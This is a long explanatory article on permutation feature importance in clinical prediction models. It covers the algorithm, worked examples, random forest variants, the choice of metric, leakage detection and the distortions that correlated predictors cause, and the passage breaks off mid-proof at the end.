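# What permutation feature importance can and cannot show about how a clinical model works

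## How permutation importance is calculated

Permutation feature importance measures how much a trained prediction model's accuracy depends on one of its inputs. An analyst randomly shuffles that input's values, such as serum lactate levels, among the patients and, without changing the model, records how much worse it predicts. Repeating this for every input produces a ranking, which medical papers often show as a bar chart. Inputs are usually called predictors, but also features, variables or covariates.

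### Scoring a prediction model

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's measurements to estimate a risk, such as the probability of dying in hospital. Its developers usually split their patients into two groups. They train the model on the first group, adjusting its internal numbers until the predicted risks fit what happened to those patients. They set the second group aside as held-out data, also called test data. A flexible model can overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in the training group that will not recur in other patients. Developers can detect this by scoring the model on the held-out patients.

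Teshale, Htun and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Social Determinants of Health and Established Risk Factors*, used this approach with data from 12,896 Australians aged 70 or over who had no cardiovascular disease at the start. They built separate models for men and women, using 70% of each group for training and 30% for testing. For men, this meant 4,118 in the training set and 1,766 in the test set.

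One kind of score is a loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are, so lower is better. For example, the squared error for a patient is the square of the difference between the outcome (1 if the patient died, 0 if they survived) and the predicted risk. If a patient with a predicted risk of 0.7 died, the squared error is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. The mean squared error is the average of the squared errors over all patients.

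The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it. Higher is better, with 1 for a perfect ordering and 0.5 for guessing. Halving every predicted risk would change the model's squared error but not its AUROC, which depends only on the order of the risks. Teshale and colleagues used the C-index, which extends the same idea to the time until an event. On the test patients, their best model for men scored 0.732 and their best for women scored 0.670.

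### The algorithm

The procedure needs a trained model and a table with one row per patient and one column per predictor. *Permutation feature importance*, from the documentation of the widely used Python library scikit-learn, describes the steps roughly as follows.

1. Score the model on the intact table.
2. Shuffle one column at random, leaving all other columns and the outcomes in place.
3. Run the same model on the altered table and score it again.
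4. Subtract the second score from the first.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh shuffles and average the results. Then restore the column and move on to the next predictor.

With K shuffles the calculation is

importance = s − (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

where s is the score on the intact table and s₁ to s_K are the scores after each shuffle. For a loss the subtraction runs the other way, loss after shuffling minus loss before, so that a positive number always means that shuffling did damage.

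Shuffling the lactate column keeps the same values but reassigns them among patients. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) stress in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* that this breaks both the column's link to the outcome and its links to the other predictors. The analyst means to break the first, but breaking the links to other predictors causes problems when predictors are correlated.

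Shuffling a predictor also destroys its interactions with other predictors. If a model treats a raised lactate as more dangerous in older patients, shuffling either lactate or age removes that interaction. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides from SLDS LMU in Munich, points out that a predictor's score therefore includes all the interactions it takes part in. The same interaction can count toward both lactate and age, so the importances need not add up to the model's total performance.

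Some authors divide the losses instead of subtracting them. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define model reliance as the loss after shuffling divided by the loss before. A ratio of 1 means the loss didn't change, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled. The ratio can also fall below 1. For example, if a model predicts higher risk from a predictor that is actually associated with survival, shuffling that predictor improves the predictions.

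For one model on one table of patients, the difference and the ratio always rank the predictors in the same order, because the original loss is the same for every predictor. The two measures can disagree when used to compare models. An increase in loss from 0.01 to 0.02 and one from 0.20 to 0.21 have the same difference, 0.01, but the ratios are 2 and 1.05. If a model makes no errors, its original loss is zero and the ratio is undefined.

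### A worked example with four patients

Take four patients and two predictors, raised lactate and age over 70, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. The model is already trained:

risk of death = 0.1 + 0.6 × lactate + 0.2 × age

| Patient | Raised lactate | Over 70 | Died | Predicted risk | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
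| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The errors sum to 0.20, so the mean squared error is 0.05.

With so few patients, there is no need to shuffle at random. Fisher and colleagues give a formula that covers every possible swap. Each patient keeps their own age and outcome but receives the lactate value of each other patient in turn, so four patients with three donors each make twelve combinations. Patient 1, for example, is over 70 and died. With patient 2's raised lactate, the predicted risk stays at 0.9 and the error at 0.01. With the normal lactate of patient 3 or patient 4, the risk falls to 0.3 and the error rises to 0.49. The next table lists all twelve errors for each predictor, with donors in numerical order.

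| Patient | Errors with another patient's lactate | Sum | Errors with another patient's age | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.09, 0.01, 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.09, 0.81, 0.81 | 1.71 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.81, 0.81, 0.09 | 1.71 | 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.09, 0.01, 0.09 | 0.19 |
| All | | 5.40 | | 0.60 |

For lactate, the mean is 5.40 / 12 = 0.45. The importance is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40 as a difference and 0.45 / 0.05 = 9 as a ratio. For age, the mean is 0.60 / 12 = 0.05, the same as before permutation, so the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1.

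Yet the model uses age in every prediction. It predicts a risk 0.2 higher for a patient over 70 than for a younger patient with the same lactate. Age scores zero because this adjustment does not improve accuracy in these patients. One of the two older patients died, as did one of the two younger patients. The age term moves the predicted risk closer to the actual outcome for patients 1 and 4 and further from it for patients 2 and 3, and these effects cancel.

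The age term makes the predictions slightly worse here. If the model treated everyone as halfway between young and old, the risks would be 0.8 and 0.2, every squared error would be 0.04, and the loss would fall from 0.05 to 0.04. Shuffling cannot detect this because a shuffled age still moves each prediction up or down by the same amounts. It compares the model's loss with real ages to its loss with shuffled ages, not to its loss without age.

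A zero therefore has more than one possible cause. The model may ignore the predictor, or it may use the predictor to no benefit, as here. In larger data a zero can also reflect the choice of loss. Ewald and colleagues construct a case in which a predictor affects only how widely outcomes scatter, and not their average. The best model under squared error predicts the average, so it has no use for that predictor, and the importance is zero despite a real association. (This can arise with an outcome like length of stay. It cannot with a yes-or-no outcome like death, where the average fixes the scatter.)

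### Random shuffles and the choice of score

In practice, analysts shuffle at random, and a single shuffle can mislead. In the example, shuffling the lactate column can produce six equally likely arrangements, with losses of 0.05, 0.29, 0.35, 0.35, 0.41 and 0.65. The first leaves every value in its original place, so an analyst who used only that shuffle would report that lactate has no importance. For age, four arrangements leave the loss at 0.05 and one raises it to 0.09. The sixth labels both patients who died as over 70 and lowers the loss to 0.01, so a single shuffle could give age an importance of −0.04.

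The six lactate losses average 0.35 rather than 0.45 because a random shuffle gives an average of one patient their own value back, and the formula for all swaps leaves those cases out. Shuffling therefore makes the importance too small by a factor of (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of patients. This reduces the importance by a quarter with four patients, but the reduction would be negligible, less than a thousandth, with the 1,766 men in the test data of Teshale and colleagues. Covering all swaps in those data would take some 3.1 million predictions for each predictor. For such cases, Fisher and colleagues also give a formula that needs fewer predictions, which splits the sample in half and exchanges values between the halves.

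Averaging over repeated shuffles removes most of the noise. The scikit-learn function shuffles each feature five times by default, according to its source code in Debian's *_permutation_importance.py*, and the documentation uses 30 shuffles in its example, a linear model of diabetes data. That model has an R² of 0.356 on held-out patients, so it accounts for roughly a third of the variation in the outcome. Shuffling a measurement labelled "s5" lowers R² by 0.204 ± 0.050, and shuffling body mass index lowers it by 0.176 ± 0.048. These margins are standard deviations across shuffles of one table with one trained model. They don't include variation from using new patients or retraining the model, so the usual error bars on an importance chart are narrower than a reader might assume.

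Importance also depends on the score used. In scikit-learn's diabetes example, replacing R² with percentage error leaves the order of the leading predictors unchanged, but the importance of sex, which ranked fourth under R², is no longer more than two standard deviations above zero. In the four-patient example, the AUROC starts at 1. Shuffling lactate lowers it to 0.5 on average, while shuffling age doesn't change it, because every patient with a raised lactate still ranks above every patient without.

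scikit-learn warns that the metric can be critical when one outcome is much rarer than the other, which is the normal situation in medicine. Of the 2,104 women in the test data of Teshale and colleagues, 169 developed cardiovascular disease, about 8%. Suppose a model never gives any of them a risk above one half. Counting a risk above one half as a prediction of disease, it is right 92% of the time. A shuffle that keeps all the risks below one half leaves that 92% untouched, and every predictor gets an importance of zero, however well the model separates high risk from low. Teshale and colleagues avoided this by measuring the drop in C-index.

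### Breiman's version for random forests

The method became popular through random forests. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which sorts patients by a series of questions about their measurements, and predicts by majority vote. Each tree trains on its own random sample of patients, drawn with repeats, which leaves out about a third of them. These out-of-bag patients serve as held-out data for that tree, so there is no need to set patients aside in advance.

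In *Random Forests* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman calculated permutation importance using each tree's out-of-bag patients, those it had not trained on. After growing a tree, he shuffled one predictor's values among these patients, ran them down the tree, and saved its classifications. He then did the same for each other predictor. Once all the trees were grown, every patient had a set of votes for each shuffled predictor, all from trees that had trained without that patient. Breiman compared the majority votes with the patients' true classes to get a misclassification rate for each predictor, and reported the percentage by which it exceeded the ordinary out-of-bag rate. This is equivalent to the ratio form, since a ratio of 3 is an increase of 200%.

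Breiman's first example was a diabetes dataset with 768 people and eight predictors. In a forest of 1,000 trees, the second predictor ranked far ahead of the others, followed by the eighth and the sixth. He then tested the ranking by using fewer predictors. The second alone gave an error of 29.7%, compared with 23.1% for all eight. Adding the eighth lowered the error only to 29.4%, because it carried some of the same information as the second.

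Breiman shuffled the inputs to each tree separately. The current version, used by Fisher and colleagues and by scikit-learn, shuffles the input to the finished model without using the model's internal structure, so the same code works for any model, including a neural network or a logistic regression. Models like these have no out-of-bag patients, so the analyst has to choose which patients to use.

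For random forests, several versions of permutation importance share one name, usually "mean decrease accuracy". In *MDA for random forests*, Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021) read the code of four packages, each with around half a million users in 2020, and found three different definitions.

| Version | Whose error | Which patients | Software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train-test | the whole forest | separate test data | scikit-learn, randomForestSRC |
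| Breiman-Cutler | each tree, then averaged | out-of-bag | randomForest, ranger, randomForestSRC |
| Ishwaran-Kogalur | the whole forest | out-of-bag | randomForestSRC |

Bénard and colleagues prove that the three versions do not converge to the same quantity even with unlimited data, and they warn that the rankings can differ. The randomForest package also divides each importance by its standard deviation. Bénard and colleagues doubt that this is wise, because a predictor with no influence has a standard deviation close to zero, and dividing by such a small number can produce a high score.

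The table's labels are slightly misleading about the method's history. Bénard and colleagues interpret the 2001 paper as calculating an error for each tree, but Breiman's text describes votes pooled over the forest. SAS also interprets it that way in *The HPFOREST Procedure*, the manual for its commercial statistics package. On that reading, the 2001 procedure is closer to the Ishwaran-Kogalur version than to the one named after Breiman. According to SAS, Breiman and Adele Cutler also withdrew the misclassification rate as a loss in 2003 because they found it too volatile with many predictors. They recommended the margin instead, which is the predicted probability of the true class minus the highest probability among the other classes. If a clinical paper reports "permutation importance from a random forest" without naming the package, readers cannot tell which version or loss it used.

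### Two other rankings in the same papers

Medical papers also report two other importance measures, and their charts look much like those for permutation importance. *Enhancing TSH-based congenital hypothyroidism screening using machine learning and resampling algorithms* (2025) describes SHAP as dividing each prediction among the predictors by comparing the model's output with and without each predictor, over all combinations of the others. Impurity importance exists only for tree-based models. It adds up how much more alike in outcome the groups of patients become at every split on a predictor.

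SHAP values, averaged over patients, also rank the predictors, but Ewald and colleagues note that SHAP uses the model's predictions and not the true outcomes. In the four-patient example, with each predictor's average as the baseline, lactate shifts each patient's predicted risk up or down by 0.3 and age shifts it by 0.1. A SHAP chart would therefore give age a third of lactate's importance, whereas permutation importance, which uses the outcomes, gives age none.

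The use of feature importance and SHAP varies by field. *A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence Models for Time-to-Event Outcome* (2024) counted 14 cardiovascular studies that used feature importance, most of them by permutation, and six that used SHAP. Among models for sepsis in intensive care, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026) found that SHAP was the most common method, followed by feature-importance rankings. Age and lactate were among the predictors those studies highlighted most. Some papers, such as *Predicting readmission rates in critically ill heart failure patients* (2025), use both methods.

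### Training or held-out patients

Impurity importance is calculated from the training patients' data, and according to the scikit-learn documentation, it can rank a predictor highly just because the model has overfitted. Permutation importance can be calculated on any dataset with outcomes, including the training data, and the importances can differ a good deal between datasets.

If a predictor has no connection to the outcome, shuffling it among held-out patients barely changes the loss, so the ratio stays around 1. An overfitted model, however, has learned a pattern between that predictor and the outcome that exists only in the training patients. Shuffling the predictor among those patients breaks the pattern and raises the loss, which makes the useless predictor look important.

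Dankers, in *PFI*, a chapter of an online textbook, measured the effect in a simulation with four unrelated predictors of known strength. The model was a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Even after careful tuning, the ratios ranged from 1.1 to 4 on the training data but only from 1 to 2.4 on the test data. When Dankers deliberately made the model overfit, the training ratios spread much wider but the test ratios hardly changed. The order of the predictors stayed the same throughout, which is mildly reassuring. But all four had a real effect on the outcome, so the simulation could not show a useless predictor ranking above a useful one, which is the error a clinical reader would mind most.

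Dankers argues that permutation importance measures how much the model relies on a predictor when computed on training data, and how much the predictor contributes to performance on new cases when computed on test data. ELI5's *permutation importance*, the manual of another Python package, similarly allows using training data to inspect a model but not to find what matters for generalization. The claim about training data seems too generous, because on either kind of data permutation importance registers only the use of a predictor that changes the loss. If the four patients in the example had been the training data, age would still have scored zero even though it shifted every prediction. Fisher and colleagues prove that training data can serve both purposes when the class of models is simple enough for the sample size, but few analysts of a flexible clinical model will be able to check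 that condition.

Held-out data is the better default for a model meant for future patients, and a large gap between training and held-out importances suggests overfitting. It also makes sense to check the held-out score before the ranking because, according to scikit-learn's documentation, a predictor with low importance in a bad model may be very important in a good one. Teshale and colleagues' ranking for women, with age first and social network second, comes from a model with a C-index of 0.670, where guessing would give 0.5. In their methods paragraph on importance, they explain the shuffle and the drop in C-index but don't specify whether they shuffled training or test patients, or how many times.

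## The case for permutation importance as a measure of what a model relies on

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici defend permutation importance by claiming less for it than many clinical papers do. They note that "variable importance" can refer to learning about the world or to describing how a model predicts. They are mostly interested in the second, so they call their quantity "model reliance". A model can rely on lactate even if lactate causes no deaths, and even if another model predicts equally well without it.

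They argue that other common methods don't measure how much a model relies on a predictor. A hypothesis test may detect a relationship but doesn't give its strength. The lasso, a fitting method that drops weak predictors, shows which predictors remain but not how much the model relies on each. Retraining without lactate produces a second model, and comparing the two doesn't measure how much either relies on lactate. Permutation importance measures reliance within a single model, even a commercial risk score with a secret formula.

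### The estimator over all pairs of patients

The four-patient example gave each patient every other patient's lactate in turn. For n patients, the general formula is

switched loss = [sum over all i ≠ j of L(yⱼ, f(x₁ᵢ, x₂ⱼ))] / (n(n − 1))

Here f is the model and L is the loss. Patient j keeps their own outcome yⱼ and other measurements x₂ⱼ but receives patient i's value of the predictor, x₁ᵢ. The target is the average loss in the whole population if each patient's value of the predictor came from an unrelated patient.

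The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples equals this target. Any two different patients in a random sample are independent draws from the population, so each term in the sum has the target as its expected value, and so does the average of the terms. Each patient appears in many terms, but this overlap affects only how much the estimate varies between samples. Leaving out each patient's own value avoids the underestimate that random shuffles produce.

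This argument holds only if the model was fixed before the analyst looked at these patients, as it is with held-out data. It applies exactly to the two losses and their difference, but their ratio can be slightly biased in small samples. Fisher and colleagues show that the estimator is a U-statistic, a kind of average that is approximately normal in large samples. An analyst can therefore calculate a confidence interval that reflects which patients happened to be in the test set, which the usual margins across shuffles do not.

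### The formula for a linear model

For a linear model and squared error, Fisher and colleagues derive the ratio exactly:

ratio = 1 + (2 / original loss) × {Cov(Y, X₁)b₁ − b₂′Cov(X₂, X₁)b₁}

Y is the outcome, X₁ is the shuffled predictor and b₁ is its coefficient in the model. X₂ stands for all the other predictors and b₂ for their coefficients. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and zero when they have no linear relationship.

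The first term in the braces is large when the predictor is strongly associated with the outcome and the model gives it a large coefficient in the same direction. If the directions disagree, the term is negative, and the ratio can fall below 1. The second term subtracts the part of the association that the other predictors already account for. For example, if older patients tend to have higher lactate and the model already adds risk for age, the prediction without lactate captures some of the link between lactate and death. Because the increase in loss is divided by the original loss, the same increase produces a larger ratio in a more accurate model.

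The difference between the two losses has a simpler form:

importance = 2 × b₁ × Cov(X₁, Y − b₂′X₂)

So the score depends on the covariance between the predictor and what is left of the outcome after subtracting the other predictors' contributions. In the four-patient example, lactate has a sample covariance of 1/3 with death and 0 with age, so its importance is 2 × 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.40, the same as the twelve combinations gave. Age also has a covariance of 0 with death, so its importance is 0.

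One advantage of permutation importance over coefficients is that it doesn't depend on the units. Changing lactate from mmol/L to mg/dL multiplies the values by about nine and divides the coefficient by the same number, so the importance stays the same.

If the coefficients minimise squared error, the formula simplifies further to 2 × b₁² × Var(X₁), because the model's remaining errors have no covariance with X₁. A predictor scores highly if its coefficient is large and its value varies a lot between patients. Fisher and colleagues note that their results extend to additive models, where each predictor contributes through its own curve. Logistic regression is additive only until its last step, which converts the total into a probability, so for most clinical risk scores the formula is a guide, not an exact result.

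### Measurement errors and missing inputs

Fisher and colleagues suggest using importance to find predictors that need precise measurement and to work out when a model might fail. Shuffling a predictor mixes up its values between patients. If a laboratory assigned a random 10% of lactate results to the wrong patients, the expected loss would rise by 10% of lactate's permutation importance. In the four-patient example, this would take the loss from 0.05 to 0.09. The same mix-up with ages would not change the expected loss, so a hospital using this model should check the lactate results first.

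Other errors need their own tests. Shuffling never changes the distribution of lactate values, so it does not simulate an analyser that adds the same amount to every result.

Missing inputs are a similar case, because hospital software often replaces a missing value with the average. Doing this for lactate in all four patients raises the loss to 0.26, compared with 0.45 after shuffling. For a linear model with the best-fitting coefficients, filling in the average increases the loss by exactly half the permutation importance, because shuffling both removes the right value and puts in a wrong one. Both methods therefore rank the inputs in the same order. The rankings could differ for a more complicated model, which is easy to check by filling in the averages and scoring the model again.

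### Looking for leakage

Leakage occurs when a model trains on information it would not have at the time of prediction. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage of Same-Admission Clinical Outcomes* describes a common form in hospital data. Staff finalise diagnostic codes after discharge, yet some models use those codes, including the one for brain death, to predict events during the same stay, such as death.

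A leaked predictor is often far more informative than any real one, so it tends to stand out in an importance ranking. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, lists implausibly high performance from one or a few features as a sign that predictors contain the outcome. *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework for paediatric respiratory disease* reports a case where a ranking exposed a leak, although it used SHAP rather than permutation importance. One text field scored unusually high because it contained phrases such as "wheeze present", which nearly stated the diagnosis, and the researchers removed the field.

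A recent study of ovarian cancer shows how the same check can go wrong. In *A leakage-aware and interpretable machine learning framework for ovarian cancer prediction*, Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi (2026) used data on 78,209 women from PLCO, a large American trial of cancer screening. They kept all 518 women who had ovarian cancer and randomly drew another 518 who did not, then trained their models on 828 of these women and tested them on the other 208. In preliminary analyses, they had found some suspiciously strong variables, which on inspection turned out to record later events. They removed eight variables, including whether the woman had died and her age at first cancer diagnosis.

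They then trained the final models and calculated permutation importance. The best model classified 76% of the test women correctly, with a reported AUROC of 0.84. Shuffling a variable called ph_ovar_sqx lowered accuracy by 0.121, which would be about 25 of the 208 women. The next most important variable, age at a questionnaire, scored 0.023. No result from CA-125, the standard blood marker for ovarian cancer, scored above 0.009. Because no variable about death or events after diagnosis ranked near the top, Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi concluded that their leakage controls had worked.

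But the top variable is very likely a leak. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Ovary Person (ovar_prsn) Data Dictionary* (2024), it records whether a woman had a history of ovarian, fallopian tube or peritoneal cancer before she entered the analysis for the trial's Supplemental Questionnaire. Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi give the same definition but class the variable as available before diagnosis. The institute's *PLCO Supplemental Questionnaire User Guide* dates the questionnaire to 2006, 13 years into the trial, and the median participant completed it nine years after joining. The trial did not admit women with known earlier ovarian cancer, according to Syfrah, a website that reproduces the trial's registry entry. A "yes" would therefore almost always record the outcome the model was supposed to predict, a cancer that developed during the trial but before the woman filled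 in the form.

This is an inference from the trial's documents, but anyone with access to the dataset could check it quickly, because it contains the timing of both the diagnosis and the questionnaire. The institute's *PLCO User Guide* warns that a questionnaire is generally not eligible for analysing a cancer that the participant had before completing it, and the data include a flag for excluding such cases. The second and third predictors in the ranking, age and days since entry at the same questionnaire, may also leak a little information about survival, because women who died before 2006 could not have completed the form and so have missing values.

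Permutation importance worked here, giving the likely leak, ph_ovar_sqx, a score five times the next highest. The mistake was to treat the ranking as proof that no leak remained. A low score would not have ruled out a leak either. The same question about cancer history, tied to an earlier diet questionnaire, scored 0.014, possibly because ph_ovar_sqx already carried much of its information. SHAP and the model's built-in importance also ranked ph_ovar_sqx first, which Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi took as support for the model. But all three rankings came from models trained on the same suspect column, so their agreement can't show that the column is legitimate. The paediatric study is more careful and includes a warning that SHAP results cannot rule out every leakage path.

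Overall performance may not reveal the leak. In *A leakage-aware entropy screening protocol for structured biomarker panel evaluation in ovarian cancer risk modelling*, several models had an AUROC of almost exactly 1 before the researchers controlled leakage and about 0.70 afterwards. Anyone would question an AUROC of 1, but 0.84 looks plausible, and a leaked variable could easily produce that score if it identified only the women diagnosed before the questionnaire. The practical rule is to look up the definition and date of every predictor, starting with the highest-scoring ones.

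### The score depends on the model, the patients and the metric

Even a correct importance score applies only to one model, one group of patients and one measure of performance. Another model with the same accuracy may rely on different predictors, which is why Fisher and colleagues calculate the range of a predictor's importance across models that perform well.

In the study by Teshale and colleagues, the ranking of predictors began with age, a urine test of kidney damage and smoking for men, and with age, social network and living arrangement for women. They concluded that social factors had more influence in women. But the best model was a random forest for men and a neural network for women, so the two rankings come from different kinds of model as well as different patients. Better evidence comes from their other analysis, in which leaving the social factors out of the same two kinds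 of model lowered the C-index by 0.008 for men and 0.024 for women. This supports the conclusion that social factors as a group contribute more in women, though it doesn't confirm the order of the individual predictors.

The same model can also give different scores in different hospitals, because in the short formula importance is proportional to the predictor's variance. Half of the men in Teshale and colleagues' training data were aged between 71.6 and 77.3, so age would score much higher, with the same coefficient, among adults of all ages. In a unit where every patient is on a ventilator, shuffling ventilator use changes nothing, so its importance is zero. *Using machine learning models to predict post-revascularization thrombosis in PAD*, a study of patients treated for narrowed leg arteries, therefore warns against comparing scores between models from separate datasets. A further complication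 in the ovarian cancer study is that its scores describe a group in which half the women had cancer, compared with 0.66% in the trial.

Permutation importance also depends on the choice of metric. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) measures importance in a heart attack model by the drop in recall, the proportion of patients with the outcome whom the model identifies. Age scored 0.105, so shuffling it would make the model miss about 10 more of every 100 such patients. This is easy to understand, but recall ignores false alarms, so the score would not show whether shuffling a predictor made the model flag many more healthy people.

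Squared error and AUROC can rank the same two predictors in opposite orders. Suppose one finding is present in 1% of patients and adds 0.50 to the risk of death, while another is present in half of patients and adds 0.04. The findings are unrelated, and the model predicts the exact risk for all 20,000 patients.

| Findings | Patients | Predicted risk | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 9,900 | 0.01 | 99 |
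| Common only | 9,900 | 0.05 | 495 |
| Rare only | 100 | 0.51 | 51 |
| Both | 100 | 0.55 | 55 |

Before shuffling, the mean squared error is 0.0309 and the AUROC is 0.718. The average effects of shuffling are as follows.

| Shuffled predictor | Rise in squared error | Drop in AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rare finding | 0.0050 | 0.073 |
| Common finding | 0.0008 | 0.145 |

The rare finding is about six times as important as the common one by squared error but only half as important by AUROC. Squared error gives a large weight to the 0.50 difference in risk, while AUROC does not account for its size. Only 106 of the 700 patients who died had the rare finding, compared with 550 who had the common one, so the common finding affects the ranking of many more of them.

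Even when importance is measured with squared error, a rare predictor can rank below a common one. If the rare finding occurred in one patient in 1,000, its importance would be 2 × 0.50² × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.0005, which is below the common finding's 0.0008. Nearly all patients would keep the same value after a shuffle, so the large errors for the few who didn't would add little to the average. The finding would still raise a patient's predicted risk from about 3% to 53%.

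## The case against shuffling correlated predictors

The rare and common findings in the last example were unrelated, so every shuffled patient was plausible. Most clinical measurements, however, are correlated with others. Creatinine tends to be high when urea is high, and heavy people tend to have large waists. Shuffling one of two correlated predictors gives some patients combinations of values that hardly ever occur, such as a weight of 45 kg and a waist of 130 cm. The model's risk estimates for these patients are extrapolations, because the patients are unlike any in its training data.

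The best-known criticism of permutation importance concerns shuffling correlated predictors. Giles Hooker and Lucas Mentch made it in a 2019 preprint, "Please Stop Permuting Features", which they later revised with Siyu Zhou and retitled *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019). The revised version gives the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. If a dataset has 500 men and 500 women, and 40 of the women are pregnant, shuffling pregnancy spreads the 40 positive values over all 1,000 patients, so on average the model has to predict for 20 pregnant men. The importance score for pregnancy then depends partly on those 20 predictions, which the training data did not constrain because it contained no pregnant men.

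Hooker and colleagues object to both the definition of permutation importance and its estimation. The definition treats each predictor as if it could vary independently of the rest, which may be unrealistic even when the model is perfect, though they accept that whether this matters depends on the application. Their main objection is about estimation. An analyst who accepts the definition may want to know how important each predictor is in the true relationship between measurements and outcome, but has only a trained model to work with. That model may resemble the truth for combinations of predictor values that many patients have and be badly wrong for combinations that no patient has, and shuffling a correlated predictor creates many of these unobserved combinations.

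### How a forest predicts for an impossible patient

Each tree in a forest sorts a new patient into a final group, or leaf, and predicts the average outcome of the training patients in that leaf. This works badly for a combination of predictor values that no training patient had, because every training patient in the leaf then differs from the new one in some important way.

Suppose half of patients have high creatinine and a 0.8 risk of death, while the rest have normal creatinine and a 0.2 risk. Urea is high in the same patients as creatinine but has no effect of its own. A forest averages the risks from two trees, one that splits on creatinine and one that splits on urea. Both trees predict the correct risk for every real patient, so the forest does too.

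Shuffling urea gives half the patients a value that contradicts their creatinine. For them one tree predicts 0.8 and the other 0.2, so the forest predicts 0.5, which is 0.3 away from the true risk. This adds 0.3² = 0.09 to their expected squared error, or 0.045 averaged over everyone. Urea therefore gets an importance of 0.045, the same as creatinine, even though creatinine determines the risk completely and urea has no effect on it.

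Hooker and colleagues found the same behaviour in real forests. They generated an outcome equal to one predictor plus a little noise, and added a second predictor that was correlated with the first at 0.9 but had no effect on the outcome. They trained a forest on 200 such observations and repeated this 100 times. The forests' predictions depended mostly on the first predictor near the training data, but on both predictors away from it. The training data lay along a diagonal, because the two predictors rise together, but the shuffled points filled the whole square. In the corners without training data, each tree took its prediction from cases at one end of the diagonal or the other, depending on where it split. Shuffling the useless predictor could therefore change a prediction substantially.

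Neural networks erred in a different way, with predictions in the empty corners that varied widely from one trained network to the next. Hooker and colleagues suspect that the networks swing widely there, much as a high-degree polynomial does outside the range of its data. Such swings increase the loss after shuffling, so they too can make a predictor look more important than it is.

### The simulation with ten predictors

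The main experiment used ten predictors with known coefficients, each spread evenly between 0 and 1:

outcome = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

The noise was small, with a standard deviation of 0.1. All predictors were independent except the first two, whose correlation was set to either 0 or 0.9. Hooker and colleagues generated 2,000 observations, trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear model, and ranked the predictors by permutation importance on the training data. They repeated this 50 times and averaged the ranks. For the forests, they also calculated out-of-bag permutation importance.

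If importance means what shuffling measures in the true formula, a predictor's importance in a linear relationship is 2 × b² × Var(X), as in the previous section. This value doesn't depend on correlation, so the first five predictors should tie, behind x₉ and x₁₀, at both correlations.

With no correlation, all three kinds of model gave this order. With a correlation of 0.9, the linear models still did, but the forests and neural networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above x₉, which has a larger coefficient.

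Hooker and colleagues add that the signals of two correlated predictors reinforce each other, which helps explain why a forest would overrate both when their effects are equal. Unreliable predictions in the empty corners cannot fully explain this. Because x₁ and x₂ rise and fall together, they jointly account for about a third of the outcome's variation, compared with a fifth for x₁₀. A tree therefore splits on one or the other early and often, and the forest captures their effect more fully than that of an uncorrelated predictor with the same coefficient.

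A second experiment varied the sample size from 100 to 5,000 and the correlation from 0 to 0.9, with 20 repetitions each. This time x₁ and x₂ had coefficients of 0.8, so they should have ranked below x₃, x₄ and x₅. In small samples, any correlation tended to push them above those three, especially in the out-of-bag version. Counting from the least important predictor, the pair's correct average rank is 4, because three predictors with a coefficient of 0.8 tie for ranks 3 to 5. (One passage of the paper gives 5 as the correct value, but a figure caption gives 4, which agrees with the coefficients.) More data removed the bias when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong, and the pair's average rank then never fell below 5. Collecting data from more patients therefore can't be relied on to remove the bias when measurements are strongly correlated.

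This matters most when researchers use the ranking to choose predictors. They often train a forest, drop the least important predictor, and repeat. Hooker and colleagues point out that this procedure could keep two near-duplicates and discard a stronger predictor that is not correlated with the others. A clinic would then collect two tests that provide much the same information and miss one that adds something new.

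Similar warnings had been appearing for over a decade. Hooker and colleagues credit Carolin Strobl and colleagues with showing in 2007 that out-of-bag importance can favour predictors that are correlated with others or have many categories. The next paper from Strobl's group, *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (2008), describes permutation importance as reliable if each tree trains on a subsample drawn without replacement, and proposes a version for correlated predictors. According to Hooker and colleagues, a large simulation study by Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, again found that the out-of-bag measure overestimates the importance of correlated predictors. They remark that such findings kept reappearing without seeming to reduce the method's use, and they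 added an explanation that covers other kinds of model too.

### A high score without any association

In these simulations, the correlated predictors had some connection to the outcome. Ewald and colleagues prove that a predictor can have a high score even when it has no connection to the outcome, either directly or through another predictor.

Let the outcome Y and the predictor X₁ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Let X₂ be an exact copy of X₁, and let the model predict x₁ − x₂. For every real patient the two values cancel, so the prediction is 0 and the expected squared error is the mean of Y², which is 1. No model could do better with these predictors, because both are independent of Y.

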